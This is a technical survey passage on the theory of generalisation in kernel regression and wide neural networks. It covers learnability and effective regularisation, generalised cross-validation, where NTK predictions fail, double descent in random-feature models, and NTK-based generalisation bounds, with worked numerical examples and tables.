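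Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived the expected test error for any kernel and data distribution, using a technique from the physics of disordered materials. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, found a simpler derivation and a form that is easier to read. It begins with the effective regularisation κ, the positive solution of

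N = Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) + α/κ

The learnability of mode i is

Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ)

and for labels with noise of variance σ²,

expected test error = E₀ × (Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)² vᵢ² + σ²), where E₀ = N/(N − Σᵢ Lᵢ²)

On average, the fit recovers a fraction Lᵢ of the target's coefficient along φᵢ. A mode is almost fully learned if λᵢ is far above κ and almost ignored if it is far below. The factor E₀ is at least 1 and accounts for the variation between training sets. If the labels are pure noise, every vᵢ is zero and the error is E₀σ², so the model does no better than one that always predicts zero. The formula thus distinguishes true labels from random ones, which the count of couplings could not do.

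Learnability has the same form as the shrinkage factor d²/(d² + α) in ridge regression, with κ in the role of α. But κ is positive even without a ridge if the model has more modes than samples, because the weak modes act as a penalty on the strong ones, as in benign overfitting. If all P eigenvalues are equal, the formula reduces to the one Hastie and colleagues found for isotropic features, once we subtract the noise in the test labels.

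A single network's prediction also depends on its random starting function f₀. The prediction is f₀ plus the result of kernel regression on the target f − f₀. We therefore get the network's expected error by adding the variance of f₀ along φᵢ to each vᵢ². Averaging the predictions of many networks removes this extra error.

### A worked example

Take N = 100 training examples, ten modes with eigenvalue 1, a thousand modes with eigenvalue 0.001, and no ridge. Then κ must satisfy

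100 = 10/(1 + κ) + (1,000 × 0.001)/(0.001 + κ)

The solution is κ ≈ 0.0101, which is close to 1/100, the sum of the weak eigenvalues divided by N. Each strong mode has a learnability of 0.99 and each weak mode has a learnability of 0.09. E₀ is about 1.22.

Suppose the labels are noiseless and the target has mean square 1. The test error is 1.22 × 0.01², or about 0.0001, if the target lies along one strong mode, and 1.22 × 0.91², or about 1.01, if it lies along one weak mode. The second error is slightly worse than that of predicting zero for every input. The kernel, training inputs and number of parameters are the same in both cases. For a target with 90% of its mean square in the strong modes and 10% in the weak ones, the error is about 0.10, because the model learns the strong part and misses nearly all of the rest.

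The parameter count matters little here. If we replace the weak modes with 100,000 modes of eigenvalue 0.00001, P rises from 1,010 to 100,010, but the error on the strong target rises only from 0.00012 to 0.00013, and E₀ falls to 1.11.

The number of samples matters much more. The table returns to the original 1,010 modes.

| N | κ | Learnability, strong | Learnability, weak | Error, strong target | Error, weak target | E₀ |
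|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.003 | 0.16 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.0001 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 500 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.49 | 0.000002 | 0.52 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.99999 | 0.99 | 0.00000001 | 0.01 | 101 |

For the weak target, ten samples give a higher test error than none, because the model wrongly fits one of the strong patterns to data from the weak one. Simon and colleagues show that, without a ridge, the first few samples raise the error for every mode whose eigenvalue is below Σλ²/(2Σλ), which is 0.45 here. E₀ is large in the last row because N is close to the number of parameters. With E₀ that large, noise of variance 0.01 would add about 1 to the test error.

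### A fixed supply of learnability

More generally, the learnability of any target f with mean square 1 is the average of f(x) times the prediction the model makes after training on f. Simon and colleagues proved that the learnabilities of any complete set of orthogonal functions add up to exactly N without a ridge, and to less than N with one. This conservation law holds exactly for every training set, whereas the test-error formula is an approximation.

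The proof starts from the prediction at x, which is Σⱼ aⱼ(x)f(xⱼ), where aⱼ(x) is the weight on training label j. The learnability of φᵢ is therefore the sum over j of φᵢ(xⱼ) times the coefficient of aⱼ along φᵢ. For each j, summing these terms over all i gives aⱼ(xⱼ), so the learnabilities add up to Σⱼ aⱼ(xⱼ). If the model interpolates, each training label has weight 1 in its own fitted value, so aⱼ(xⱼ) = 1 and the total is N.

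With a ridge, the same sum is the effective degrees of freedom. This count is N for every interpolating model, but the individual learnabilities show how it is divided among the modes. In the example with 100 samples, the ten strong modes account for 9.9 units and the thousand weak ones for 90.1. Each further sample adds one unit, divided among the modes in proportion to Lᵢ(1 − Lᵢ). Almost 99.9% of the unit from the 101st sample would thus go to the weak modes, since the strong ones are already almost fully learned.

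A kernel that gives more learnability to some functions must therefore give less to others, and the test error for a target of learnability L is at least (1 − L)². Simon and colleagues apply this to the parity function, which reports whether a string of d bits contains an odd number of ones. For odd d, a rotation-invariant kernel, such as the NTK of a fully connected network, needs at least 2^(d−1)(1 − √ε) samples to reach an error of ε. With 21 bits and ε = 0.25, that is 524,288 samples, a quarter of all possible inputs.

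Whether a kernel suits a task therefore depends on which of the kernel's modes make up the target. Canatar and colleagues used the NTK of a two-layer network to compare two tasks on MNIST digits, telling 0 from 1 and telling 8 from 9. The kernel's eigenvalues were nearly the same for both tasks, but more of the target lay in the top modes for 0 versus 1. The error on that task fell faster as the training set grew, closely following the formula.

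### Estimating the error from training data

The formula needs the kernel's spectrum and the target's coefficients, which nobody knows exactly for real data. Researchers usually estimate both from a large labelled sample. Generalised cross-validation (GCV), which Craven and Wahba introduced in 1978, avoids this by using only the training set:

GCV = training error/(1 − df(α)/N)²

Here df(α) is the effective degrees of freedom. For example, if a model trained on 1,000 samples has 800 effective degrees of freedom and a training error of 0.02, the estimated test error is 0.02/0.2² = 0.5.

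We can derive GCV from the theory above. The equation for κ says that total learnability is N − α/κ. This total is also about df(α), so 1 − df(α)/N is about α/(Nκ). In the theory, the training error is (α/(Nκ))² times the test error, and dividing by that factor recovers the test error. As α goes to zero, the training error and the denominator both vanish, but their ratio approaches

N yᵀΘ_XX⁻²y/(tr Θ_XX⁻¹)²

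where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. GCV can therefore give a useful estimate even for a model with no training error at all.

*Kernel Alignment Risk Estimator* (Jacot, Şimşek and colleagues, 2020) uses random matrix theory to derive an estimate of test error from training data. The estimate was very accurate for several classical kernels on MNIST and on Higgs, a particle physics data set.

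In *More Than a Toy*, Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) tested GCV on kernels from much larger networks. They formed NTKs from the gradients of ResNets with 18 to 101 layers, either untrained or pretrained on ImageNet, and used them for regression on five image datasets, varying the number of samples and the ridge penalty. Over 90% of the GCV estimates were within 0.09 of the actual test error, in both absolute and relative terms, even where test error was far above training error.

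The table gives the correlation between three estimates and the actual test error.

| Kernel and data | GCV | Spectrum only | Norm of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, untrained, Fashion-MNIST | 0.996 | 0.080 | −0.584 |
| ResNet-18, pretrained, CIFAR-10 | 0.999 | 0.977 | −0.641 |
| ResNet-34, pretrained, CIFAR-100 | 0.996 | 0.846 | −0.507 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained, Flowers-102 | 0.999 | 0.665 | −0.786 |
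| ResNet-101, pretrained, Food-101 | 0.979 | 0.718 | −0.483 |

The norm estimate divides the length of the fitted weight vector by √N, as norm-based bounds do. This ratio grew with more data while the test error fell, so the estimate predicted the wrong trend. The spectrum-only estimate assumes that the target has no preferred directions. It did worse than GCV even after Wei and colleagues tuned its two constants to the actual test errors.

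In the same experiments, pretrained kernels predicted better than untrained ones because more of the target lay along their top modes. Their eigenvalues fell off more slowly, which means a higher effective dimension and challenges the idea that pretraining helps by making representations simpler. A complexity measure based on eigenvalues alone would have ranked the untrained kernels as better. On CIFAR-100, the error of the untrained ResNet-34 kernel fell as N^(−0.014) and that of the pretrained one as N^(−0.124), so doubling the data cut the error by about 1% and 8% respectively.

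### Predicting the spectrum from the data

GCV estimates the error of an already fitted model. A more ambitious goal is to predict the whole learning curve, the test error at every sample size, from simple facts about the data.

Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, did this for rotation-invariant kernels. They start from the variances γ₁, γ₂, … of the data along its principal directions, and approximate the eigenfunctions by polynomials in the corresponding coordinates. A polynomial with leading powers k₁, k₂, … and total degree k has the approximate eigenvalue

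λ = cₖ × γ₁^k₁ × γ₂^k₂ × …

where cₖ depends on the kernel. If γ₁ is 1 and γ₂ is 0.1, a pattern in the square of the first coordinate has an eigenvalue 100 times that of a pattern in the square of the second, so the kernel learns it from far fewer samples.

The method predicted learning curves on CIFAR-5m (a large synthetic imitation of CIFAR-10), on images of house numbers and on ImageNet, using polynomial coefficients of the target measured from labelled data. It does not build a kernel matrix, which for the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10 would have 1.8 billion distinct entries. It uses the covariance of the 3,072 pixel values instead, which has 4.7 million, however many images there are. However, it assumes that the data are close enough to Gaussian for the kernel being used. The approximation got worse on simpler data, such as MNIST and tables of measurements, and for kernels that respond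 to very small differences between inputs.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) applied a similar analysis to in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its input. Each input contained seven example pairs from a linear rule, followed by a question about the same rule. The training data used only 16 rules. The theory predicted that a kernel would first learn the average rule, then a general method that also works on new rules, and finally the 16 training rules. Error on new rules should therefore fall and then rise as the number of training inputs grows. Experiments with up to 50,000 inputs agreed closely with the predicted curves. The analysis also seems relevant to transformers, which memorised the rules much later when Turnbull and Simon removed the statistical quirks that, according to the theory, a model needs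 to memorise them.

### Where the formula misjudges a kernel

The usual derivations treat the eigenfunctions' values at the training points as independent Gaussian numbers, which they are not, so the formula's success on images needs an explanation. Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024), in *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*, proved that the formula and GCV are accurate under weaker conditions, including for interpolating models. Roughly, the top eigenfunctions must not take extreme values too often, and the remaining modes together must act like a ridge penalty. In their MNIST experiment, the formula closely matched the error of kernel regression with a five-layer ReLU network's NTK and no ridge, for up to 20,000 training images. But they estimated the spectrum and the coefficients from 25,000 images, so the experiment confirms the formula without showing that it reduces the data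 needed.

The formula can fail for inputs with few dimensions. Tomasini, Sclocchi and Wyart (2022), in *Failure and success of the spectral bias prediction for Kernel Ridge Regression*, studied inputs on a line, labelled +1 to the right of zero and −1 to the left, with few inputs near zero. They used the Laplace kernel, which decays exponentially with distance, and almost no ridge. The regression's prediction is then wrong only between the nearest training points on each side of zero. That gap holds about 1/N of the inputs, where N is the number of training points, so the error falls as 1/N. If the density of inputs grows in proportion to the distance from zero, the formula instead predicts that the error falls as N^(−4/3). In that case, the formula predicts that ten times as much data would cut the error by a factor of about 21, but the real factor is 10.

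The formula goes wrong here because it assumes that the random details of the training set average out, whereas the error depends on two particular points. A large enough ridge restores the averaging. The mistake in the exponent also disappears as the number of dimensions grows, which may be why the formula works so well on images.

*Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) shows that GCV estimates the test error incorrectly if the training examples are correlated, as in a time series. The paper derives a corrected estimator for the case where the noise has the same correlations as the inputs, but using it requires knowing those correlations.

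### Where the kernel misjudges the network

Even if the formula is accurate for the kernel, the kernel can be a poor model of the network. Early comparisons with networks were encouraging, however. Simon and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers of 500 neurons on synthetic tasks and on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the formula predicted both learnability and test error well. On one task, the predictions held even at a width of 20. Canatar and colleagues trained a network with 50,000 hidden neurons on a simple linear target, and it followed the formula until the training set became too large for its width.

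The theory also explains why a network's test error hardly depends on the size of its training set early in training. Simon and colleagues treat early stopping as a ridge penalty with α/N held fixed. In the worked example with α/N = 0.1, κ is 0.12 for 100 samples and 0.10 for 1,000, so the extra data change little. Without a ridge, κ would fall by a factor of 1,000.

The differences become visible with larger training sets. In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) compared a convolutional network with its own kernels at telling dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, and fitted a power law N^(−β) to the test error.

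| Model | β | Fall in error with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| NTK of the untrained finite network | 0.185 | 35% |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 39% |
| Trained network | 0.307 | 51% |

The network kept its advantage under different learning rates, optimisers and stopping rules. With the training set fixed at 4,000 images, widening the network first lowered its test error, then raised it towards that of the infinite-width kernel. The widest networks are the simplest by the count of couplings, but here they had higher test error than narrower ones.

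Vyas and colleagues also looked at extensions of the theory that let the NTK change but hold its higher-order counterparts fixed, among which they count the work of Roberts, Yaida and Hanin. In their networks, these higher-order quantities changed substantially during training, which suggests that the first correction in 1/n would not be enough to predict these networks either.

The size of the gap depends on the task. *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) found that a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 had a learning curve similar to its NTK's up to about 10,000 samples. On targets that depend on only a few directions in the input, or on a few products of its entries, fully connected networks began to outperform their NTKs after about 1,000 samples and reached errors smaller by orders of magnitude.

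The conservation law explains why such targets are hard for a fixed kernel. Suppose that each input has 100 random entries of ±1 and the label is the product of three of them. There are 161,700 such products, and a rotation-invariant kernel gives them all the same eigenvalue. With 10,000 samples, the law therefore limits each product's learnability to at most 10,000/161,700, or about 0.06, so the error is at least 0.88. This limit does not apply to a network that can learn during training which three entries matter. In their overview *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that linearised networks often overestimate how much data real networks need.

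*Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) compares a network that predicts a critical temperature with kernel regression using the network's NTK. The network had an error of 2.11 kelvin. Kernel regression had an error of 21.7 kelvin with the NTK from before training and 2.24 kelvin with the NTK from after training. Kernel regression therefore came close to the network's error, but only with a kernel that the training labels had already shaped, and the infinite-width theory cannot supply that kernel in advance.

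## Can the effective theory reproduce double descent?

The effective theory's expansion in 1/n, where n is the network's width, does not produce the double descent peak. It holds the number of training examples N fixed while n grows, so it applies far beyond the interpolation threshold, where test error levels off. Calculations that let N and n grow together produce the peak, but so far only for models whose features stay fixed during training.

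### The order of the limits

A random-feature model, in which training adjusts only the output weights of n hidden neurons, shows where the expansion fails. Its kernel is an average over the neurons,

K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = (1/n) Σₐ φₐ(xᵢ)φₐ(xⱼ)

where φₐ(x) is the output of neuron a. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every φₐ(xᵢ) be an independent Gaussian number with mean 0 and variance 1. At infinite width, the N × N matrix of kernel values between training inputs is the identity matrix I. At finite width it is I + Δ, where the entries of Δ are random numbers of order 1/√n.

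Predictions depend on the inverse of this matrix, which we can expand as I − Δ + Δ² − … The average of Δ is zero. A diagonal entry of Δ² is the sum of the squares of the N entries in one row of Δ. The square of the row's diagonal entry averages 2/n and the other N − 1 squares average 1/n, so to first order in 1/n

average inverse kernel ≈ (1 + (N + 1)/n) I

For Gaussian features there is also an exact result, which holds when n is greater than N + 1:

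average inverse kernel = n/(n − N − 1) × I

Fitting label noise of variance σ² increases the expected test error by σ²N/n times this factor. The product is σ²N/(n − N − 1), the ridgeless variance formula for a finite number of samples. The table compares the exact and first-order factors for N = 100.

| Width n | Exact factor | First-order factor | Corrections needed for 1% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
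| 10,000 | 1.0102 | 1.0101 | 1 |
| 200 | 2.02 | 1.51 | 6 |
| 110 | 12.2 | 1.92 | 53 |

The exact factor is the sum of the series 1 + x + x² + … with x = (N + 1)/n. Near the threshold, x is close to 1, so the terms hardly shrink. In the effective theory's count, the 53rd correction would involve functions of 108 inputs. When n is below N, the matrix has no inverse, because an average over n features has a rank of at most n. The first-order factor, 1 + x, does not reflect this and rises smoothly as n falls, from 2.01 at n = 100 to 3.02 at n = 50.

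The expansion in this example is in N/n rather than 1/n. If N stays at 100 while n grows, N/n goes to zero and the first correction becomes arbitrarily accurate, but n is then far above the threshold near n = 100. If both grow with n = 2N, the exact factor approaches 2 while the first-order factor approaches 1.5. Because accuracy depends on the ratio, a model with a million features and 500,000 examples is described no better than one with 200 features and 100 examples.

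### Loop corrections with a fixed training set

Physicists call the terms of such expansions loop corrections, after the loops in the diagrams used to organise them. In *Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models*, Kim (2026) calculated the first correction for random features with a fixed training set and a positive ridge penalty γ. The uncorrected prediction replaces each network's kernel with the average kernel G. The correction accounts for the covariances of the kernel's entries across random draws of the features.

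For the training error, it is enough to know how the kernel values between training inputs vary. The test error also depends on how these values vary together with the kernel values between training and test inputs. Kim proves that no formula can recover this information from the training inputs alone. Two models can have identical features at every training input but differ at a new input, where one model's features are zero and the other's match those of a training input. The two models have the same training error and the same correction to it, but different corrections to the test error.

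Kim tested the correction on 32 training inputs, each a single number, with targets such as sin(2x) and |x|. The models had between 256 and 2,048 features, and each average covered 6,000 random draws. With γ = 0.1, the correction brought the prediction closer to the true average in all 126 comparisons, which covered the training error, the test error and the gap between them at seven widths in six settings. By a conservative estimate, it reduced the discrepancy by a factor of at least 10.7, with a median of 72. In a separate test with γ = 0.2, leaving out the covariances between training and test inputs made the discrepancy in the predicted test error 2.6 to 4.1 times as large as with no correction.

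To find where the method fails, Kim measured

q = ‖(G + γI)⁻¹Δ‖

where Δ is the difference between one network's kernel matrix and G, and ‖·‖ is the most that a matrix can stretch a vector. A correction based on small fluctuations becomes unreliable when q is around 1. With γ = 0.001, every draw in some settings had a q of at least 1, and with γ = 1 none did. The average of q also predicted how much error remained after the correction, with rank correlations of 0.82 for the training error and 0.95 for the test error. Width alone is therefore a poor guide to accuracy, since a wide model with a weak penalty can have a larger q than a narrower one with a strong penalty.

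In the Gaussian example with N = 100 and no penalty, q rises from about 0.2 at n = 10,000 to 1 near n = 580 and about 2.8 at n = 110. The first-order factor is still only 3% too low at n = 580, so q = 1 is an early warning.

Kim's main experiments use 8 to 64 features per training example, well to the right of the peak, and the penalty keeps the inverse from diverging. As the training set size N increased, the correction to the training error shrank with γ = 0.01 but grew with γ = 0.2, so the results also follow no simple rule for larger training sets.

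### Letting N and n grow together

Letting N and n go to infinity with their ratio fixed preserves the peak. Each power of N/n then stays constant, so the calculation must sum them all. In the Gaussian example the sum is n/(n − N), which diverges at n = N. The limit drops only the 1 in n − N − 1, which is negligible when both N and n are large.

In *The generalization error of random features regression*, Mei and Montanari (2019) used random matrix theory to derive a formula for the test error of a network with a nonlinear activation function and random, untrained hidden weights. They let the number of input dimensions grow in proportion to N and n. The predicted error peaks at n = N and agrees very well with simulations.

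The double descent peak in random features models differs from the one in isotropic linear regression, where only the variance diverges. With random features, the squared bias also diverges as the penalty goes to zero, so the peak appears even when the labels contain no noise. The part of the target that the features cannot represent acts as noise.

Beyond the peak, the unpenalised error falls steadily as features are added. For any fixed penalty, the lowest error comes with infinitely many features per example. The best penalty removes the peak, but when the signal is strong enough relative to the noise, the best penalty for a very wide model is zero. Mei and Montanari attribute this to the nonlinear part of the activation function, which already acts like a ridge penalty by adding roughly a constant to the diagonal of the kernel matrix.

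Physicists have derived the peak with methods closer to those of the effective theory. In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) wanted to explain why the loss of language models falls as a power of model size and data. Roberts also helped develop the effective theory. In their setup, each input has a very large number of hidden variables, whose variances fall as a power law, λᵢ ∝ i^(−1−α). The labels depend on all of these variables, but the trained model receives only n random combinations of them. The paper averages over the data and the features using diagrams from particle physics. When N and n are both large, only planar diagrams matter, which are those that can be drawn without crossing lines. There are infinitely many, but one can sum them.

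The result has a simple form. Let κ(m) be the effective regularisation in the kernel test-error formula for m samples and no ridge, and let D(m) = mκ(m). Without label noise or a penalty, the test loss is proportional to

D(n)/(1 − n/N) when n < N

D(N)/(1 − N/n) when n > N

The numerators describe how much of the target the model could learn with n features or N examples, whichever is smaller, and they fall roughly as m^(−α). The denominators produce the peak. Unless the labels are noisy, exchanging n and N leaves the loss unchanged, so 50 features and 100 examples give the same loss as 100 features and 50 examples.

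Maloney and colleagues solved the model without a ridge penalty, and *Neural Scaling Laws From Large-N Field Theory* (Zhang, 2024) extended the solution to a ridge penalty of any size. The table uses these results for N = 100 features and α = 1, with the loss of an infinitely wide model set to 1.

| Features n | Loss without penalty | Loss with best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.1 | 11.0 |
| 50 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
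| 90 | 11.1 | 2.1 |
| 110 | 11.0 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.11 | 1.10 |

The column without a penalty shows a full double descent, with a first minimum at n = 50 and lower losses far beyond the peak. In the column with the best penalty, the loss is 1 + N/n. For α = 1, but not in general, this equals the first-order expansion of the unpenalised loss 1/(1 − N/n). The truncated series therefore misses the peak but, by coincidence, gives the right loss for a well-regularised model.

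In numerical examples with 400 samples, Zhang found that a penalty 100 times too small lowered the peak without removing it, and a penalty 100 times too large raised the loss at every model size. Away from the threshold, a penalty that was too small made little difference.

Maloney and colleagues conclude that double descent is an artefact of leaving out regularisation near the threshold. They consider it more useful to increase the size of the model and the dataset together, because increasing only one eventually stops helping. The conclusion is sound for their model, but they caution that it may not carry over to networks that learn their own features. In the experiments of Nakkiran and colleagues, for example, early stopping did not always remove the peak.

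One can also calculate a peak without taking any limit. Klishin and colleagues did this for sea temperature reconstructions by deriving the error from the actual sensor positions, whereas random matrix theory would average over random positions. Their formula gave the peak's location and height, including when it came before the number of sensors reached the number of patterns. It took about 3 seconds to compute, compared with 50 minutes for measuring the errors directly. This works because the reconstruction is linear and its patterns are fixed in advance.

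### Where the threshold lies

In a random-feature model, each output has its own n weights and N labels to fit, so the threshold is near n = N however many outputs there are. In a fully trained network, the outputs share the hidden weights, so P parameters have to fit N labels for each of C outputs, and the threshold is near P = NC. For a linearised network, this follows from the neural tangent kernel (NTK), whose matrix for all examples and outputs has NC rows but rank at most P, and therefore has no inverse when P is below NC.

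The two thresholds can fall at very different widths. The network that Belkin and colleagues trained on 4,000 images of digits reached its threshold at about 50 hidden neurons, whereas the random-features rule would put it at 4,000. Both rules are only approximate for real networks.

For the cropped CIFAR-10 images, NC is 500,000, which corresponds to a network with a single hidden layer of about 212 neurons. Its depth-to-width ratio r is about 0.01, so the effective theory would normally apply, even though the network's test error could be close to the peak.

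The test error can even have two peaks when all of a network's layers are trained. In *The Neural Tangent Kernel in High Dimensions*, Adlam and Pennington (2020) studied regression with the NTK of a network with d inputs, one hidden layer of n neurons and one output. This kernel is the sum of a part from the first-layer weights, with a rank of at most dn, and a part from the second-layer weights, with a rank of at most n. With N training examples, the test error can therefore peak near n = N/d and near n = N. For 1,000 examples and 100 inputs, these widths are 10 and 1,000 neurons, or about 1,000 and 100,000 parameters.

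Adlam and Pennington derived an exact formula for the error around n = N, in the limit where N, n and d grow together. For some activation functions and noise levels, the error rises again there before its final fall, a pattern they call triple descent. They attribute this second peak to the second-layer part of the kernel, which behaves like a random-feature model with its own threshold. The peak stays finite because the first-layer part is already invertible at this width.

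Their formula keeps the NTK fixed at its value at initialisation. They point out that this may be inaccurate when the network's width n is not much larger than the number of training examples N, which is the case at both peaks. However, they observed triple descent in finite networks trained by gradient descent. At widths between the two peaks, a network can fit every label even though n is smaller than N, so interpolation does not guarantee that corrections in 1/n are small.

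### Noise from the starting weights

Random matrix theory gives exact answers for simplified models. *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (Geiger, Jacot and colleagues, 2019) instead gives an approximate account of real, fully trained networks. It proposes that test error falls after the peak because wider networks depend less on their random starting weights.

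For squared loss, the expected error of one network is the error of the average network plus the variance around that average. The NTK at the start of training is an average over neurons, so it differs between networks by about 1/√n. The trained functions differ by a similar amount, so their variance shrinks as 1/n. In a deep network P grows as n², so the variance shrinks as P^(−1/2).

A similar argument applies to classification. Random variation shifts the boundary between two classes slightly in either direction. The first-order effects of these shifts on the error cancel on average, leaving an increase proportional to the square of the shifts, which is again of order 1/n.

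The networks' different starting functions also cause variation that does not vanish with width, but Geiger and colleagues expected it to be negligible in their experiments because they had many training examples.

Geiger and colleagues tested the idea on networks with five hidden layers that classified 10,000 MNIST digits as odd or even from ten numbers per image. They trained 20 networks of each size from different starting weights. The test error of single networks peaked at the threshold and then declined slowly. When they averaged the outputs of the 20 networks, the test error was almost flat beyond the threshold. Their fitted curve gives a single network a test error of about 6.5% with 100,000 parameters and 5.9% with a million, approaching 5.4% at infinite width. When they did not fix the exponent in advance, the error removed by averaging fell with the number of parameters P as P^(−0.42),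 fairly close to the predicted P^(−0.5).

On CIFAR-10 they used a small convolutional network and varied the number of filters in each layer. The threshold was just below 28 filters.

| Networks | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single networks with 40 to 64 filters | about 67–72% |
| Best single networks (1,280 filters) | about 77.5% |
| Average of 20 networks with 40 to 64 filters | 80.5–80.7% |

Averaging several networks can also take fewer weights than widening one. The number of weights between two convolutional layers grows as the square of the number of filters, so twenty networks with 64 filters per layer together have about a twentieth as many of these weights as one network with 1,280.

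The nearly flat MNIST curve is good evidence that the second descent there comes mainly from reduced noise rather than a better average function. On CIFAR-10 the average function may even get slightly worse with width, since the best average came from networks with 64 filters in an experiment that tested up to 2,048. Geiger and colleagues suggest that changes in the NTK during training could explain this. *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning* (2020) also attributes the second descent to noise from the starting weights, and recommends averaging networks just beyond the threshold.

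The scaling with 1/n breaks down near the threshold. Geiger and colleagues used a hinge loss, which is zero once every training example is on the correct side of the boundary by a fixed margin. A network with barely enough parameters can separate the examples only by a margin that is small relative to its typical output, so it has to scale up its output to reach the fixed margin. They estimate that the output grows as 1/(P − P*), where P* is the number of parameters at the threshold, and their measurements roughly agreed. Differences between networks also became very large, which explains both the peak and why averaging stops helping near the threshold.

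### Which part of the curve each calculation covers

The effective theory's first correction includes the variance of the NTK, which Geiger and colleagues treat as the source of the noise. The correction can therefore describe the end of the second descent, where the remaining excess error shrinks as 1/n. The other calculations cover different parts of the curve.

| Calculation | Held fixed | Part of the curve it covers |
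|---|---|---|
| Infinite-width limit | N | The final level of test error |
| First correction in 1/n | N and depth | The approach to that level |
| Kim's loop correction | N and the ridge penalty | The same approach for random features, and closer to the threshold if the penalty is strong |
| Mei and Montanari; Maloney and colleagues; Zhang | n/N | Both descents and the peak, for random features |
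| Adlam and Pennington | n/N and d/N | The possible second peak near n = N, for a fixed NTK |
| Geiger and colleagues | N | The approach to the final level and, roughly, the peak, for trained networks |

An exact theory of the peak in a fully trained network would have to keep every power of N/n and let the kernel change during training. None of these calculations does both. Maloney and colleagues suggest combining their approach with the effective theory's treatment of networks that learn features, but leave that calculation to future work.

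## Where do the effective theory and generalisation bounds meet?

The kernels of the effective theory can supply the complexity term of a generalisation bound. This term combines a kernel with the training labels, so unlike a count of couplings, it differs between true and random labels. One such bound uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK) to calculate how far the weights must move to fit the labels. Another uses the marginal likelihood, the probability that a random untrained network already gives the right labels. The second bound has closely tracked the test error of many architectures, but researchers disagree about whether this likelihood is a sound guide to generalisation.

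### A bound from the neural tangent kernel

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, studied a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Gradient descent trains the weights into the hidden neurons, and the outgoing weights keep their random signs. Every input has length 1, and the labels lie between −1 and 1. At infinite width, the NTK of this network is

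H(x, x′) = (x·x′)(π − ψ)/(2π)

where ψ is the angle between x and x′. Let H also stand for the N × N matrix of these values between training inputs. If the network is wide enough and starts with outputs close to zero, then with high probability

test loss ≤ √(2yᵀH⁻¹y/N) + a smaller term that shrinks roughly as 1/√N

The bound requires a loss that lies between 0 and 1 and changes no faster than the prediction. For labels of ±1, it also holds for the error rate. The network's width does not appear in the bound.

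The main term follows from the linearised network. Let the columns of a matrix Z be the gradients of the network's output at the N training inputs, so that H = ZᵀZ. A change Δ in the weights fits the labels if ZᵀΔ = y. Gradient descent finds the shortest such change, Δ = ZH⁻¹y, and its squared length is

‖Δ‖² = yᵀH⁻¹ZᵀZH⁻¹y = yᵀH⁻¹y

The trained network therefore belongs to the class of networks whose weights lie within a distance B = √(yᵀH⁻¹y) of their starting values. The Rademacher complexity of this class, which measures how well its networks can match random signs, is at most B√(tr H)/N. Every diagonal entry of H is ½, so this upper limit equals B/√(2N), and doubling it gives the main term of the generalisation bound.

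The proof also has to show that a finite network stays close to its linear approximation, which requires a very wide network. The convergence theorem that Arora and colleagues build on requires a width of order N⁶, where N is the number of training examples. For 10,000 examples, the N⁶ factor alone is 10²⁴.

### Why true labels are easier than random ones

Arora and colleagues wanted to explain two results of the random-label experiments: networks fit true labels faster than random ones, and only the true labels lead to good predictions. Both depend on how the labels line up with the eigenvectors vᵢ of H. If λᵢ is the eigenvalue of vᵢ and η is the learning rate, the squared training error after k steps is approximately

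Σᵢ (1 − ηλᵢ)²ᵏ (vᵢ·y)²

Training quickly fits the part of the labels that lies along an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue λᵢ. That part also adds little to yᵀH⁻¹y, because H⁻¹ divides it by λᵢ. The table is for labels of squared length N that lie along a single eigenvector, with a learning rate of 0.01.

| Eigenvalue | Main term of the bound | Steps until 1% of the error is left |
|---|---|---|
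| 10 | 0.45 | 44 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 458 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 4,603 |

The bound is useful only for the labels in the top row. Bounds of 1.4 and 4.5 are vacuous because the loss cannot exceed 1.

The bound is always vacuous for random labels. They spread evenly over the eigenvectors of H, so yᵀH⁻¹y averages Σᵢ 1/λᵢ. The eigenvalues have a mean of ½, so their reciprocals have a mean of at least 2, and the bound's main term, √(2yᵀH⁻¹y/N), is about 2 or more whatever the images are. In experiments on two classes of MNIST and two of CIFAR, Arora and colleagues found that true labels lay mostly along the top eigenvectors. When they replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones, the main term and the test error rose together.

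The bound also gives guarantees for particular targets. If the labels are a linear function of the input with a coefficient vector of length 1, √(yᵀH⁻¹y) is at most 3 for any number of examples. The main term is then at most 3√(2/N), which falls to 0.1 at 1,800 examples.

However, the bound is very sensitive to small components of the labels along kernel eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. If 95% of the labels' squared length lies along eigenvectors with huge eigenvalues and 5% along one with eigenvalue 0.1, the 5% alone brings the main term to 1. The average-case formula for kernel regression would typically add an error comparable to the 5% that the model misses. Wei and colleagues' norm estimate, which predicted the wrong trend as data grew, was essentially √(yᵀΘ⁻¹y/N). This quantity is therefore better for separating true labels from random ones than for predicting a learning curve.

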